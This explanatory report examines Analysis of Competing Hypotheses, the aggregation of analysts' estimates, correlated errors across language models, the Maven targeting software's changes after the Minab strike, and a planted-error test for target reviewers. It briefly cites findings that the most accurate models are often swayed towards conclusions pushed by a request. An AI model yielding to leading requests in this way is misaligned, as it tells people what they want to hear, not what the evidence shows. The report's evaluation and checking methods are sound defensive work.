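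Dhami, Belton and Mandel then examined how the same 50 analysts had used the information. Those using ACH were less likely to take account of relevant base rates, the starting probabilities that the matrix omits. Both papers describe the same experiment, so they do not show two independent failures of the method.

In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used evidence from sources of varying reliability, which is closer to real intelligence work, and again found no advantage for ACH. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence.

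Simple statistics did better. Mandel and colleagues first corrected each analyst's probabilities to fit the rules of probability, then combined the analysts' answers. Suppose one analyst gives 70% for a workshop, 30% for a clinic and 15% for a warehouse, which add up to 115%. Subtracting five points from each gives 65%, 25% and 10%, the closest set that adds up to 100%.

Averaging analysts' estimates cancels some of their errors. If the evidence supports a probability of 60% and three analysts say 40%, 65% and 90%, their average error is about 18 points. The mean of their estimates is 65%, which is off by only 5 points. An agency can do this after the analysts have finished, without changing how they work. It can also give more weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent, which further improved accuracy in earlier research.

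ACH still has supporters in the intelligence services, who believe it encourages critical thinking and counters bias, and British and American handbooks recommend it. Their view is reasonable, because the experiments gave people a set of hypotheses and asked for probabilities, whereas in real work the analyst may never have thought of the right hypothesis. Adding a blank column headed "clinic" could help more than any improvement in calculating probabilities. A finished matrix also lets a reviewer see where two analysts disagree.

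The trials neither support nor rule out the idea that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) helps analysts think of hypotheses they would have missed, and the method takes time. Until someone shows that it does help in this way, an agency has better reason to use a plain list of alternatives and then average separate estimates.

### Language models that use these techniques

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such techniques help models come up with hypotheses. They took 988 cases from sources such as accident investigations, company accounts and scientific papers, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen models then proposed explanations, first directly and then with a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming, adapted from an intelligence handbook.

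Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into ratings. Without the techniques, the best and worst models were about 365 points apart. The techniques raised the rating of Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, by 88 points but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two strongest, by almost 60. Across all 15 models, the techniques' effect was almost unrelated to a model's original strength.

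The losses may partly result from what the researchers call candidate compression, in which a model working through the steps loses possible explanations that the exercise is meant to preserve. The judge's rankings agreed closely with those of human experts over 1,500 comparisons, but both assessed how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true. An agency therefore can't assume that a technique will help its model, and needs to test the two together.

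Developers are building these techniques into products before such tests exist. *GroundWork* (2026) lets an analyst set out two competing judgements and compare them with a collection of documents. Its evaluation consists of sample scenarios and expert comments, so it does not show whether users reach better conclusions.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for finding software faults in heavy vehicles. Several model "analysts" use different techniques in separate sessions, and each must record at least one piece of evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. Human teams could copy this good rule. The system also ranks an explanation higher when several analysts agree, which is safe only if the analysts tend to make different mistakes.

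### Why a second model is a weak check

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

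Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so buying from two companies does not solve the problem. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both were wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. Disagreement between models may be more useful than agreement, because an analyst can use it to choose which answers to check.

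*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula converts a correlation r into the number of independent forecasters that would be as useful as a group of n:

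effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three people whose forecast errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2, and a hundred to only 1.3. Some correlation is inevitable, because an event that surprises everyone makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other studies with different questions, so the size of the gap between people and models is uncertain.

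Correlated errors can greatly reduce how much a second model's agreement supports a judgement. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options, and both call the hall a workshop. If their errors were independent, the second model would repeat a particular wrong answer only about 3% of the time, and its agreement would raise the probability that the hall is a workshop from 90% to 99.6%. Now suppose that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. Agreement then raises the probability only to 96.6%, so the chance of error is about eight times as high as with independent errors.

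Choosing the strongest model as the checker may not help. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that the most accurate under neutral conditions were often the most easily swayed when the request pushed towards a conclusion. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

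A second model can still catch some errors. In Shin's test with medical cases, a second model caught every danger that a narrow report had left out, but it had an open instruction and the full case, which included the omitted facts. Adding more models cannot uncover a fact that is missing from the file they all read.

### Checks that use new evidence

Suppose the file on the hall contains only the old workshop entry, and the analyst puts the chance that the hall is now a clinic at 20%. Ten models that read the entry will probably all answer "workshop". Counting their agreement as support would be circular validation, so the chance of a clinic stays at 20%.

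An internet search can do much more. Suppose a search finds a medical listing at the address for 60% of clinics and, by mistake, for 1% of workshops. A listing then raises the chance that the building is a clinic from 20% to about 94%. Without a listing, the chance falls only to about 9%, because 40% of clinics have none. Finding a listing is therefore an excellent reason to stop a strike, but the lack of one is poor grounds for carrying it out.

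New evidence also has to be independent of the old. An online map may have copied its label from an old government map, which an analyst can check by tracing the label to its origin. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school, and checking for that requires a different kind of observation, such as a photograph of the gate.

The Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm was partly a check of this kind. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the programme's strategy called for mapping where civilians were in real time. The administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. Nobody has tested that claim, but the target database lacked the kind of information this mapping could provide, such as where children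 gather each morning.

### What changed in Maven after the Minab strike

Central Command (CENTCOM), Palantir and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information on civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

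Reassessing the same intelligence can expose a contradiction, such as two reports that give a building different functions, but it cannot help if every report repeats the same old mistake. Adding open sources is more promising, because the school in Minab had been in online business listings for years.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so a planner can see a flag on a wrong entry while that entry remains available to later planners and to anyone working in another system. The public account does not cover whether the military has now linked the target database to the tool that held the 2019 note about the school. It also does not cover who must act on a flag, or how quickly.

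There are also no published figures on how many outdated entries the new functions catch or how many false alarms they raise. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could cause another such strike. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

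### Official rules that apply to AI

Pentagon policy requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One (2026), and officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. A person who approves an old entry without examining it still complies with this policy, because it assigns responsibility without requiring any particular evidence. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds. That speed is an advantage in war, but it gives the person selecting targets more to approve in the same time.

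ODNI's directive applies to every analytic product, including written analysis, whatever tools the analyst used, although it does not mention AI. It requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind a judgement, which on a natural reading includes a model's part in the work. To meet the standard on sources, an analyst would also have to give the dates of the documents the model summarised, because the date of the summary does not show how old they are.

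A useful note in the report would give the model and version, the exact request and the documents the model received. A reviewer could then repeat the request with different wording, or notice, for example, that the newest document was six years old. The directive does not require this much detail.

### A test with 59 planted errors

An agency can test its checks by planting known errors. For example, it could use this method to estimate how often its reviewers and their software miss a building whose use has changed.

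The test team finds 59 former military buildings that are now clinics, schools or other civilian sites. It restores each building's old military entry in a copy of the database, then mixes these entries with 941 that someone has recently confirmed by direct observation. The copy must stay separate from the operational database, or the test could cause analysts to mistake a civilian site for a military one.

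Reviewers work through the 1,000 entries with their usual software and deadlines, without knowing which ones the team altered. The team counts an error as caught only if the building comes off the target list in time. By that standard, the analyst's 2019 note would count as a miss because it never reached the people choosing targets.

Suppose the reviewers catch all 59. If they really missed 5% of such cases, the chance of a perfect result would be:

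0.95^59 = 0.048, or 4.8%

A perfect result would be even less likely at any higher miss rate, so the agency can be 95% confident that the miss rate on cases like these is below about 5%. The next table gives the number of planted cases the agency would need for other limits.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed if none is missed | Cases needed if one is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
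| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

If the reviewers miss one of the 59, the agency can rule out only a miss rate above about 8%. It should decide on the number of cases beforehand and report every run, because a perfect score is very weak evidence if the team repeated the test until it got one.

The team also has to count false alarms, because reviewers who rejected every entry would catch all 59 errors. If reviewers wrongly remove 94 of the 941 correct entries, the false-alarm rate is about 10%, and commanders would have to decide whether that is acceptable. A person with the answer key should do the scoring, since a model might make the same errors as the software under test.

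False premises need their own test cases. The team could ask a model to "confirm that the workshop is still operating" at halls the team knows are clinics, and count how often the model corrects the request. With 30 outdated entries and 29 false premises, a perfect score would still rule out a miss rate of 5% or more for the mixture, but only about 10% or more for each type separately.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and typical. A test on 59 schools with football pitches is much easier than one on 59 clinics in old workshops, and reviewers may get ten buildings on one former base all right or all wrong for the same reason. The result applies to the software version and workload tested. Reviewers who have an hour for each entry may do much worse when they have five minutes.

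If 20 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, reviewers with a true miss rate of 5% would still leave an average of one of them on the list.

The team also cannot plant a kind of error it has not thought of. Before the Belgrade strike, a careful team might have planted outdated embassy addresses. It would have had little reason to plant a building located by extrapolating street numbers, because planners had not used that method for any other target in the campaign.
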